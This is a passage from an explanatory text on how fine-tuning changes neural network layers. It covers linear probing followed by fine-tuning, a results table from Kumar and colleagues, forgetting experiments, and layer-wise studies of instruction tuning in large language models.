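$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\, v\, x_i^\top.$$

Every term contains a training input $x_i$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then $x_i^\top u = 0$, so $Bu$ never changes. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only for inputs like the training data, but all inputs use the same output layer.

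Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, and the network has one pretrained feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The feature already equals the correct output, so the output weight $v$ only has to become 1. Fine-tuning starts with $v = 0$, and $x_2$ is 0 in every training example.

A linear probe changes only $v$, reaches $v = 1$ and is correct for every input. Fine-tuning raises $v$ and $b_1$ together and stops when $v b_1 = 1$. With very small steps, it stops at about $v = 0.79$ and $b_1 = 1.27$, with $b_2$ still at 1. The network now fits all its training data, but for the input $(0, 1)$ it outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

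The remedy is to train the new output layer first and then fine-tune the whole network, as the Keras guide recommends. In the example, $v$ is already 1 when fine-tuning begins, so no error remains to distort the feature. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten shifts in the data. The table gives some of their results, in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
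|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, other photographs | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Sketches | Sketches | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.6 |
| Sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Average of all datasets | In-distribution | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Average of all datasets | Out-of-distribution | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

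Ordinary fine-tuning still did worse than the linear probe when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, averaging 61.3 per cent against the probe's 67.1. The two-step method changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Ordinary fine-tuning beat the linear probe on test sets that closely copied the training data, which is consistent with the theory. It could also do better when the pretrained features were weaker. The proofs cover only networks without nonlinear steps, and the guarantee for the two-step method also assumes perfect features. But as predicted, fine-tuning changed real networks' features more for images like the training data than for other images. Merchant and colleagues had found the same pattern in BERT, whose representations of ordinary Wikipedia sentences stayed much closer to the originals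 than its representations of text from the new task did.

Training the output layer first also reduced forgetting. In their experiment with two CIFAR-10 tasks, Ramasesh and colleagues trained only the new output layer for up to five passes before training the other layers too. All three networks kept more of their accuracy on the first task and did about as well on the second. So part of the change that fine-tuning makes to a network is caused by starting with a bad output layer.

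### Instruction tuning in large language models

Most large language models go through a second round of training after they have learned to predict text. In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune this base model on instructions paired with good responses. The model still has to predict tokens, so it keeps its output layer, which avoids the disruption that a randomly initialized one would cause.

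Fine-tuning often changes late layers most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of each layer in OLMo2-13B, an open language model. The change was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose steadily after the midpoint. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The two versions had similar activations at every depth on ordinary web text, but their later layers differed on instructions.

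The second result also shows fine-tuning mostly affecting inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data. It fits the idea that early layers parse the text, which a model needs to do with or without instruction tuning. But the researchers mention that Google may simply have trained only the later layers.

The layers that change most are not necessarily the ones that matter most. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) compared how much each layer's weights changed with how much accuracy improved. The two correlated in every model at about 60 per cent of the network's depth. Patterns of weight change were also most similar across models in the middle layers. This correlation doesn't show that the middle layers caused the improvement.

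Instruction tuning can also change how strongly a model uses a component without moving its function to other layers. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) studied the attention heads that matter when a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. In three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 28 to 36 layers, these heads were mostly in the upper half of the network before and after tuning, and their median position moved by at most two layers. A 2024 study had found the main changes from instruction tuning in the lower and middle layers. *Rewired or Gated?* argues that both findings can be right if tuning adjusts the late heads in place.

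Fine-tuning can also change some parts of a transformer block more than others, which a comparison of whole blocks would miss. In three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, *Weight Patching* (2026) found that instruction tuning changed the weights of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, much more than those of the attention layers throughout the network.

### Layers shaped by two tasks

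The general-to-specific pattern describes a network after one round of training. After a second round, fine-tuning on new data, the early layers may still fit the original images or texts, especially if fine-tuning was short or the network was large. The early layers can then be the part of the network least suited to the new data, as with the corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

The late layers adapt to the new task but keep much of what they learned before. Merchant and colleagues probed BERT for eight grammatical and semantic properties before and after fine-tuning. Most scores fell by no more than 2 points, and the largest drop was 2.9, although none of the three new tasks trained the model on most of these properties. For comparison, replacing BERT with a randomly initialised copy lowered the scores by 6 to 41 points.

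The X-ray networks also kept a trace of ImageNet in their last stage. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had a CKA similarity of 0.16 there, compared with 0.04 for two trained from scratch. These scores are all low, and some of the difference may come from sharing a starting point, whether or not it was pretrained. Still, a late layer in a fine-tuned network can look specific to the new task in one test and useful for the old one in another. The best layer can also move quickly. In vision transformers, the probe curves peaked in the middle before fine-tuning and at the end afterwards.

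None of this allows anyone to read a layer's specificity from the size of its weight change. Ramasesh and colleagues give the clearest counterexample. They consider a network whose features $g(x)$ stay fixed while the output weights learn a second task. One step of training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the network's output for an old image $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \big(g(x) \cdot g(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')},$$

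where the sum runs over the new images $x'$ and $L$ is the loss. If the features of the old and new images are at right angles, every dot product is zero. The output weights can then change by any amount without affecting the old task.

Ramasesh and colleagues rotated the features of the second task's images. As the network learned this task, telling cats from horses, its final weights became less and less like those it had learned for the first task, but it could still tell cars from planes as well as before.
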